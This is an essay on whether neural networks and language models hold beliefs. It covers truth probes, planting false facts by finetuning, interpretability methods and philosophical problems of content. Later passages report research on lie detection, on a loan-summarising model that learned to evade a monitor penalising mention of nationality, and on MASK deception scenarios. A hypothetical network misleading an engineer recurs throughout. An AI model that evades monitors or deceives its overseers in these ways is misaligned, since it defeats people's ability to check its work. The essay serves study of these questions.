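| Subject | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

For the last column, the training data included the plain versions of the test sentences, and negated sentences about the other subject. The probes still did only a little better than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong whenever it was right about the plain version. The actual figure of 37% suggests that "not" had some effect on the probes' answers, but far less than it should have.

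Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels from photographs where all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand instead, and call a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe could similarly learn to detect sentences that are true and contain no negation, or sentences that most people believe. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can train such a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and they most want to use it on statements they can't. A flood probe has the same problem if its training data contain only floods that someone foresaw.

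Another method avoids labels altogether. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. The training minimises

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $p$ is the probe's output. The first term penalises the probe if its probabilities for the two sentences don't add up to 1. The second penalises it for hedging by giving both sentences 0.5. This builds one kind of coherence into the probe, in the hope that truth is the only thing in the activations that has it.

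But a probe that gives every plain sentence 1 and every negated sentence 0 gets a perfect score, whatever is true. The method includes a step to prevent this, by removing the average difference between the two kinds of sentence. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the step didn't work. At the fourth-last layer, their probes gave plain sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, and accuracy across their tests was only 50% to 57%. They argue that better preparation of the data wouldn't remove the underlying difficulty. For any claim $x$, let $C$ be the claim that $x$ is commonly believed. Then

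$$P(x \land C) + P(\lnot x \lor \lnot C) = 1$$

So a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as coherent as a probe for truth.

An accurate probe also may not measure the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

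*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether probes work on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that it also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring nearly every false one above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. One explanation is that the early layers register whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" go together, and the model only later combines this with "not". If so, a probe at an early layer detects an association between ideas rather than a judgement about a claim.

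*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with a classifier that uses only a sentence's wording. Some of the probes were trained on sentences saying that one number is larger or smaller than another. These were 97% accurate on sentences about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. This is impressive, since the two subjects have almost nothing in common. But probes trained only on "larger than" sentences correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" sentences in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55% in one with 70 billion. The wording classifier scored 0% on these, as you would expect if it had learned to label a sentence true when it mentioned a big number first.

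The probes also do worse when a model has learned to say the opposite of what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models and confirmed their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Activation-based detectors worked fairly well on models that were only told to lie, and better on more capable ones, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still achieved 82% balanced accuracy, though partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

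Truth probes therefore do well on accuracy within their training subjects, but less reliably on uniformity and coherence. A representationalist could conclude that language models have no general representation of truth, or that they have one and the early probes missed it. The improvement in the middle layers favours the second conclusion, at least for simple statements. An interpretationist would first suspect a fault in the probe. If a model consistently answers questions about the earth's orbit correctly, she would say that it knows the earth orbits the sun, regardless of how a probe classifies its activations.

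### Teaching a model something false

With ordinary facts, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects what the model believes or simply what is true, because the two usually coincide. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, separated them by trying to give models false beliefs. They used 24 invented facts in four groups, which ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense:

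| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

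They compared three ways of planting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B, another model from Meta. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was a targeted edit to the weights, like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third, synthetic document finetuning, continued the model's training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

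Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model held a fact in three ways. They tested generality with tasks in which the fact mattered but didn't come up directly. A model that had learned cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked for its real opinion, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue with it for four turns. They also used truth probes to check whether the model's activations represented the fact the same way as other things the model took to be true.

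The surgical edits did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the planted fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents also used it and usually defended it, except for some of the egregiously false facts. More time to think made little difference. In one transcript, a model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated challenges the models still gave up the fact more readily than models trained on documents about it.

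Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to the planted facts. In both prompted models and models trained on documents, the probes usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregiously false claims. From the probes alone, we would conclude that a prompted model believed the planted fact, even though the debate suggested that it had been playing along.

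They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they hadn't planted, and trained probes to separate the false from the true. They left one fact out of each training run and tested the probe on it. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible falsehoods had apparently become indistinguishable from real knowledge, at least to a linear probe.

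But when a probe picks out a planted fact, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded to features for truth and falsehood, but also to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have used this difference. The features for hypothetical scenarios are consistent with the model supposing the claim for the sake of argument.

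The tests of generality provide evidence about coherence and uniformity, since they check whether the model draws consistent conclusions in different subjects. They also show that the training affected the model's decisions, but not that the state the probes detected was responsible. Showing that would require intervening on the state. A representationalist would be most willing to attribute belief where a plausible falsehood passed every test. She should also conclude from the prompted models that a standard truth probe can't reliably tell belief from supposition.

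An interpretationist can explain the prompted models more easily than the model that had learned the false law of gravity. If the prompted models were going along with the prompt, we would expect them to use the fact and to drop it under pressure. The other model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as an error. Neither belief nor disbelief in the law explains both behaviours, so an interpretationist who wants to account for both has to conclude that the model's belief depends on the task.

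### What a model can put into words

Probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead used a method that lists the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning while most of its activity goes on in the background. For example, while you read, your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, but you can describe an image that pops into your head (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

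The method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model writes later. For a layer $\ell$, it computes the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at that layer for the word at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 different texts, so it reflects what a pattern generally disposes the model to say, and not its effect in one context. Since the model already has a fixed way to turn its last activations into scores for words, this gives a direction at each layer for every word in its vocabulary.

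Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

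The same swap can affect many kinds of question. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they were made twice as strong. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. This is better evidence for uniformity than the Othello results, because several different calculations used the same state. The failures show, however, that this uniformity is far from universal.

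A state can strongly affect a network's answer while taking up only a small part of its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for an unspoken step like "spider" without using the lens, the lens directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the relevant lens directions fixed, so that later layers couldn't restore the concept there.

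In other experiments, a model used information without putting it in this form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when someone asked how long the lines were. Swapping those numbers changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

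Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. They don't claim that a model has everything the theory attributes to the brain, such as separate processors that compete for access to the workspace. They describe the lens as an imperfect approximation that finds only concepts the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, so it may miss some of what a model is reasoning with.

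The interventions are good evidence that networks use these representations, but they concern single concepts, not whole claims. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated text, the topic still sometimes appeared in the lens, although it almost never did without any instruction about it. So if the lens showed "flood" in the reservoir network just before the gate opened, that wouldn't show that the network expected a flood.

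After the swap in the Spanish passages, an interpretationist would have to say that the model believed the passage was French when answering questions about it and Spanish when continuing it. A representationalist who thinks a belief must be available for many kinds of reasoning could say that the model believed the passage was French, and that a separate routine continued it in Spanish. If the reservoir network's decision about the gate used information about the flood only in the way that the model used the length of its lines, this representationalist might say that the network didn't know about the flood. They might say this even though the information had guided the network's decision and the network could have told the engineer about it if she had asked the right question.

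## Whether internal structure fixes what a state is about

Even if a state inside the reservoir network clearly guides the network's behavior, investigators might not be able to determine what the state represents from a complete description of the network's internals.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett illustrated the problem with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he called a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a US quarter, the detector enters a state we can call "accept". It also accepts some worthless metal slugs, which we would normally call mistakes. Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as US quarters, so the detector accepts them too. "Accept" might still mean that a US quarter has arrived, or it might now mean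 that a quarter-balboa has arrived, or a coin of either kind.

Nothing inside the detector settles this. As Dennett points out, it is physically just like one the Panamanian government might have ordered for its own coins. But the answer determines which coins the detector is wrong to accept. These are local coins if the state means "quarter" and American ones if it means "quarter-balboa".

It is tempting to say that the state means "either", but this leads to what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may take it for a horse. If a thought represented whatever causes it, hers would mean "horse or cow in the dark", and she would have made no mistake. We could excuse any error in this way, so no state could ever misrepresent anything. Looking for the content that best correlates with a state doesn't help, because for any two contents $A$ and $B$,

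$$P(A \lor B \mid s) \geq P(A \mid s)$$

The "accept" state is always at least as good a sign of a quarter or a slug as it is of a quarter.

One answer is that design history determines what the state means. The makers built the detector to find quarters, so "accept" means "quarter", and accepting a balboa is a mistake. This is hard to defend if the local Pepsi distributor then chooses the machine because it detects balboas, since every sale for years afterwards would involve a mistake. Dennett agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that the distributor's choice gives the detector a new function, and that accepting balboas is then correct from the first coin.

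If the state means whatever its present users rely on it to detect, a new contract could change its meaning without changing anything in the machine. Dennett says that if the machine had reached Panama by accident and nobody had yet put it to use, its first acceptance of a coin there would mean nothing. In an airport shop that takes both currencies, present use would again make the state mean "either coin".

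Fodor's own answer relies on causal dependence. Cows in the dark cause thoughts of horses only because horses do, whereas horses would cause those thoughts even if cows never did, so the thoughts are about horses. This works well for cows, but quarters and balboas both trigger the detector through their size, weight and metal, and neither connection depends on the other. At most, the state means "disc of this size, weight and metal". A good enough slug is also such a disc, so accepting it would no longer be an error.

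Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant, because he thought artefacts have only the meaning people give them, while human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to people and vending machines. Even if Fodor is right about artefacts, his distinction doesn't help much with a neural network. The makers of a coin detector decide what its states are for, but nobody decides what a particular pattern of activations is for, because training produces it.

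### Floods and harmless high water

Suppose a pattern in the reservoir network appears on 100 simulated afternoons. The town floods on 80 of them. On the other 20, the river rises just as high, but the flood wall holds. The pattern could mean "the town will flood", in which case it is wrong 20 times, or "the river will be high", in which case it is never wrong.

If the town flooded every time the river was high in the training data, training history would not favour "flood" over "high water" as a description of what the pattern detects. If the operators penalised the network for missing floods, the pattern would have survived training because it helped to predict them, which seems to favour "flood". But it helped by tracking high water, so we could just as well say that training selected it for detecting high water.

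Investigators could instead look at how the rest of the network uses the pattern. If the pattern makes the network warn the school, that suggests it means "flood". If it feeds a forecast of the river level further downstream, that suggests it means "high water". A useful pattern might well do both.

To test causal dependence, they could go back to the simulated blocked drain, which floods the town at low water. If the pattern doesn't appear, floods trigger it only through high water, while high water triggers it even without a flood, so by Fodor's test it means "high water". But high water triggers the pattern only through the gauges, so the same reasoning might imply that it means "the gauges read high" and that the network has no states about rivers at all. Bennett's method for interpreting the monkey's warning cry suggests where to stop. If the pattern also appears when the network receives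 a photograph of the river or a typed message from a bridge keeper, "high water" explains all the cases and no single sensor reading does.

Finding the state has therefore narrowed the disagreement. Readings A and B differed on whether the network thought wet ground almost certain or very unlikely, but the investigators are now choosing between two related claims about water. The choice still matters to a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe. If the pattern just means "high water", the network knew about the flood only if it also had the information that water this high gets over the wall, and combined the two.

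Even Readings A and B can become possible again, because an activation's value does not by itself determine its scale. Suppose one activation is 2.94 and rises or falls with the evidence that the ground is wet. If it records the natural logarithm of the odds, 2.94 corresponds to a confidence of 95%. But an interpreter could first subtract 5.89 from every value, and the same activation would then correspond to 5%. New evidence changes the log odds by the same amount on either scale. To choose between them, we need a rule, such as matching the confidence to how often the ground is wet at that activation. That rule favours 95% if the ground is wet on 95% of such days, but it assumes that the network's confidence is well calibrated.

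### The rock that runs a program

If interpreters could translate internal states however they liked, they could find almost anything in almost any object. Hilary Putnam argued for this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He compared a machine that alternates between two states, going through ABABABA in seven steps, with a rock watched from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because signals from its surroundings keep altering it. So we can group its states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and the rest as B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, and with a different grouping it would go through the steps of any other such machine. In 1990, John Searle argued more loosely that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

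If this were enough to implement a computation, the rock would implement the same computation as a network that foresees a flood. Anyone who thought knowledge depended only on computation would then have to say that the rock also foresees the flood.

Some people object that Putnam's groups are unnatural. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. He replies instead that a real implementation must also support counterfactuals. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must go on to one that counts as B. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because slightly different weather at 12:01 might have put it in a state that belonged to neither group. A program also specifies what happens from states that it never reaches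 on a given run, and Putnam's grouping leaves these out.

Chalmers then shows that this condition is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. For any program that takes no input, we can group the combinations of clock and dial states so that the object implements the program, including its counterfactual transitions.

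It is harder for an object to count as running a program that takes inputs, because the object must at least give the right outputs. But any object that gives those outputs, has a dial and records every input implements every program with the same input-output behaviour. Suppose a device with a dial records every number typed into it and always prints zero. Suppose also that a program tests whether each number is prime, then prints zero regardless. By this definition the device is running the program, though it never tests a number. Chalmers finds this result quite counterintuitive.

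His solution is to describe a program's state as a list of separate parts, each with its own value. A physical system implements the program only if each part corresponds to a different region of the system and the regions affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program.

*Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder by Bishop (2002), argues that any open physical system goes through the steps of one particular run of a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Going through those steps is not enough for attributing knowledge, because whether a network knew of a flood depends partly on what it would have done in other weather. Shagrir raises a more worrying objection, that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, still allow one system to implement several different complex programs at once.

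### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Researchers who study neural networks use a test much like the one Chalmers proposed. They write down an algorithm that the network might be following and look for a map $\phi$ that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Suppose one variable is whether the ground is wet. They run the network on a dry day and a wet day, translate both sets of activations, and copy the wet day's value of that variable into the dry day's translation $\phi(h_{\text{dry}})$. They translate the result $z$ back into activations,

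$$h' = \phi^{-1}(z)$$

and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of successes is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map within each layer, a perfect match always exists between a network and an algorithm, given five assumptions:

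1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
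5. The network already solves the task correctly on every input.

The match covers only swaps of values that actual inputs, or earlier swaps of this kind, could produce. Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem applies to any algorithm that solves the same task, but to no others.

In the proof, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so each contains a full record of the input, much like the record in Chalmers's zero-printing device. The map can write that record into every variable. When a swap then produces a combination that no input would produce, the map sends it to activations that give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

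Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to see whether researchers could find them in practice. In one task, a network receives four items and judges whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. They tested an algorithm that works out whether each pair matches and then compares the answers. Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, fitted this algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%. But an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their non-linear map not being powerful enough.

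They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. Only models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the result suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model.

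An intervention of this kind is therefore weak evidence if the map is complex enough to solve the task on its own. The simplest Othello interventions avoid this problem because they used a single fixed direction. But if an investigator needed a complex non-linear map to find "the town will flood" in the reservoir network, the evidence would be weak even if every swap produced the expected orders.

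### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map might still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. It had two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

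They assumed that an explanation consists of logic gates, so that each neuron it includes stands for something that is either true or false. They called two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they involved different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places in the network. Then they searched in two ways:

| Search | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a part of the network, then interpret it | The part computes exclusive or by itself, and each neuron's activations consistently match a logic gate | 85 parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each |
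| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | Swapping values in the network always has the same effect as in the algorithm | Both of the algorithms tried, with 159 mappings between them |

The searches found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The first test is fairly weak, since a part that can compute the answer by itself may not be the part the network relies on. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test.

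Suppose this network compared two floodgates and sounded an alarm when one was open and the other shut. Under one explanation, a middle neuron might represent that at least one gate is open. Under another, it might represent that the left gate is open and the right one shut. Investigators asking what the network had registered about the left gate could get different answers from explanations that had passed the same test.

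When Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The number fell as they trained a single network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its final layers that each reproduced what those layers did.

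These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and their tasks are very simple. A network that uses the same states for thousands of tasks may have far fewer admissible interpretations, as the experiment with several gates suggests. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks needs to show why.

### Which restrictions are more than a choice

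One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps exclude most of the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues found, and the accuracy of their linear maps roughly tracked the language model's performance on the task. But they admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some information isn't stored linearly, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The interpreter has to choose how complex a map may be, but once she has chosen, whether a given map fits is a fact about the network.

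Investigators can make the limit depend less on the interpreter by allowing only what the network's later layers could read. Each layer can do only so much with the activations it receives, so the network's own design would then set the limit. In the equality task, the non-linear map had ten layers and the network had three, so the map could extract things that the rest of the network could not. In the Othello network, a linear map finds "mine" and "yours" much more easily than "black" and "white", which is a reason to think that the later layers use "mine" and "yours".

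Simplicity is less useful for choosing among the explanations that remain. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one, and they question whether one extra neuron should count against an entirely different account of what a network does.

Success on new inputs is a more demanding test, and interpreters cannot choose whether a map passes it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so interpreters still have to decide how different the new inputs should be. New inputs also cannot separate explanations that make the same predictions about them. Apart from added noise, the exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs, so if an explanation is right about all four, there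 are no others to test it on.

Training history is also a fact that interpreters don't choose. It rules out the matches with random networks, because training never selected any of their states for anything. It doesn't narrow down the explanations of the exclusive-or network, because one training run produced all the parts and mappings that passed. And if training history determines what a state is about, a pattern could mean "flood" in one network and "high water" in another with identical weights and behavior, because the two had learned from different data. Someone applying the ban would then have to treat the first as having known about the flood and the second as not having known, even though no test on the networks themselves could tell them apart.

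With enough simulations, investigators could learn exactly when the pattern in the reservoir network appears and what it makes the network do. They could predict that it would appear on an afternoon when the river was high and the wall held. They still wouldn't know whether the network was then mistaken about a flood or right about the river. That depends on whether the pattern's content comes from training, use or causal dependence, which they couldn't learn from the simulations.

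## Models whose words and actions point to different beliefs

Less than an hour after the reservoir network moved the plant's trucks off the flood plain, it told the engineer that the release was safe. We need to explain why it said this if it believed the town would flood, or why it moved the trucks if it didn't. It may also be not quite accurate to say either that it believed the town would flood or that it didn't.

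### Matching a profile

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered man reacts angrily to small provocations, gets frustrated quickly and takes a long time to cool off after a fight. Similarly, someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will say so if asked, look there when she wants one, offer beer to a thirsty guest, conclude that the fridge isn't empty and be surprised if she opens it and finds none. Schwitzgebel holds that having a trait or a belief is just fitting such a profile closely enough. No single item in the profile is necessary or sufficient, and how close a fit we should require depends on why we are asking.

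Like Dennett, Schwitzgebel ties belief to what someone would do, but his profiles also include the conclusions they would draw and the feelings they would have. According to Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Schwitzgebel calls his own view superficial, in contrast to deep accounts such as representationalism, which identify a belief with whatever produces the pattern of dispositions. The feelings are hard to apply to a neural network, since nobody knows whether one can feel surprise. But no item in a profile is essential, so investigators could leave the feelings out and see how much of the rest the network fits.

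Failing to act on a belief doesn't always count against having it. Schwitzgebel's character Joe is so stingy with his beer that he won't admit to having any, but he still believes it is in the fridge. We excuse his denial because he makes it only when a visitor might want a beer, and once the visitor leaves, he acts like someone who believes the beer is there. If the reservoir network was lying to the engineer, we should expect it to reveal what it knew whenever it had no reason to hide it. Investigators could ask it about the same water levels on a day when it had no release planned. If it still said that the town was safe, its answer to the engineer would start to look like evidence that it didn't expect a flood.

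### Between believing and not believing

Sometimes a person has no excuse for fitting only part of the profile. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if their own were superior. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that such a person believes this or that she doesn't. We can describe what she says, how she treats people and what she expects of them, but a simple yes or no about whether she believes it will mislead someone about how she will behave.

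Ignorance of a related fact can have the same effect. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. It is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. A network might likewise predict that floodwater will cover certain squares on a map without connecting those squares to the town. It would know a good deal about the flood but still fail to warn the residents.

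Some critics reply that people in these cases just have a middling degree of confidence. That explains some of the cases, but middling confidence produces its own pattern of speech and action. Someone who is 50% sure there is beer in her fridge will say "maybe" and might buy some on the way home. The person who affirms racial equality speaks as if she were certain of it but acts as if she assumed something else, and no single degree of confidence predicts both.

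Her case also differs from that of an agent whose behaviour fits two rival sets of beliefs. Readings A and B of the reservoir network each assigned it an exact degree of confidence, 95% or 5%, and each predicted all the choices in question. Neither simple description fits Schwitzgebel's in-between believer, because "she believes in equality" gets her behaviour wrong and "she doesn't" gets her speech wrong. The man with the lump in his neck could be either kind of case. We supposed earlier that two rival accounts of his beliefs each explained everything he did. But if we have to invent a new excuse for every cancelled appointment to maintain that he believes he is well, and for every holiday booking to maintain that he believes he is ill, he is more like the in-between believer.

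### Why it is hard to label a lie

We could excuse Joe because we knew he was stingy. Smith and colleagues, who broadly accept Dennett's view of belief, call beliefs, desires and actions a triad, because knowing two of them often lets you work out the third. We usually have a good idea of an animal's desires, which mostly concern feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. If a hungry dog ignores the cupboard and noses at the bin, we can infer that it thinks the food is in the bin.

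Nobody has a comparable list for language models. One could say that a model wants to reduce its error in training, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals want to spread their genes, which isn't something animals think about. So we often know neither what a model believes nor what it wants, and its actions alone can't settle both, as the trade-off between Readings A and B showed. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its words. It is easy to catch a chatbot contradicting itself, but hard to tell which statement, if either, expresses what it believes. Its beliefs also seem to change with context far more than the beliefs of people or animals.

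This makes it hard to find clear examples for testing a deception detector, which is meant to flag when an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A bluffing poker player is a better example than a stick insect or an opossum, because she bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. The stick insect misleads birds with its body and the opossum plays dead by instinct, so neither is a useful example.

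It can be hard to tell which of these a model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss one that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people without any grasp of why. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

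A less ambitious goal would be to look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its motives, so that researchers would need to know only its beliefs. But if someone trains a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears, the model might know that its answer is wrong, or it might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Researchers who deliberately train a false belief into a model, as Slocum and colleagues did, still have to check whether it really has the belief.

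Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test a lie detector without labels. Two equally good liars play a game in which lying helps, and one of them uses the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is probably picking up something useful. But it might have learned only a feature of the game, such as which role a player has, so researchers would need to try it on other games.

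Even when beliefs, desires and actions fit together well, the content of a belief may be unspecific. Suppose you get to the office, notice that you don't have your keycard and tell a colleague that you left it at home. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper fact about whether you believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. This is fairly harmless, since each of these beliefs implies that you can't open the office door. Similarly, a network could expect the town to flood without there being any fact about which streets it expected the water to reach.

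### Playing a part or changing a belief

Researchers have had difficulty getting ordinary AI assistants to deceive anyone, so they often put the models in a fictional situation that encourages it. MASK, a set of tests designed to measure honesty, does this. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that the agent could easily blame on power cuts, and the President arrives and asks whether everything is secure.

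When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as if it were writing a story. If it was, the assurance was part of the fiction, and Gemini didn't lie to anyone.

To find out whether models take these scenarios seriously, Smith and colleagues showed the opening instructions to several Google models. They asked each model to reason about whether it would be likely to meet such instructions in real use, then answer yes or no. For comparison, they also used instructions that developers had written for real products. All the models except Gemma, a smaller one, judged most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than the real instructions. Newer and larger models were generally more sceptical.

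A yes-or-no question about realism may itself make a model suspicious, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote the instructions probably had. For MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for the real instructions. This doesn't show that Gemini was thinking about tests while it played the secret service agent. It may have recognized the test only when asked, as a person might notice that a coin is fake only when someone asks about it. The stage directions are better evidence on this point, because Gemini wrote them before anyone had asked about realism.

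Another test shows how following instructions can look like lying. Its designers asked models a multiple-choice question about viruses, told them to reply with a single letter, and said that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon while a wrong one would prevent this. A model that knows the answer and gives a wrong one seems to be deceiving the user. But Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse while still giving a letter as instructed, though they allow that it might have wanted to deceive and failed to keep quiet about it.

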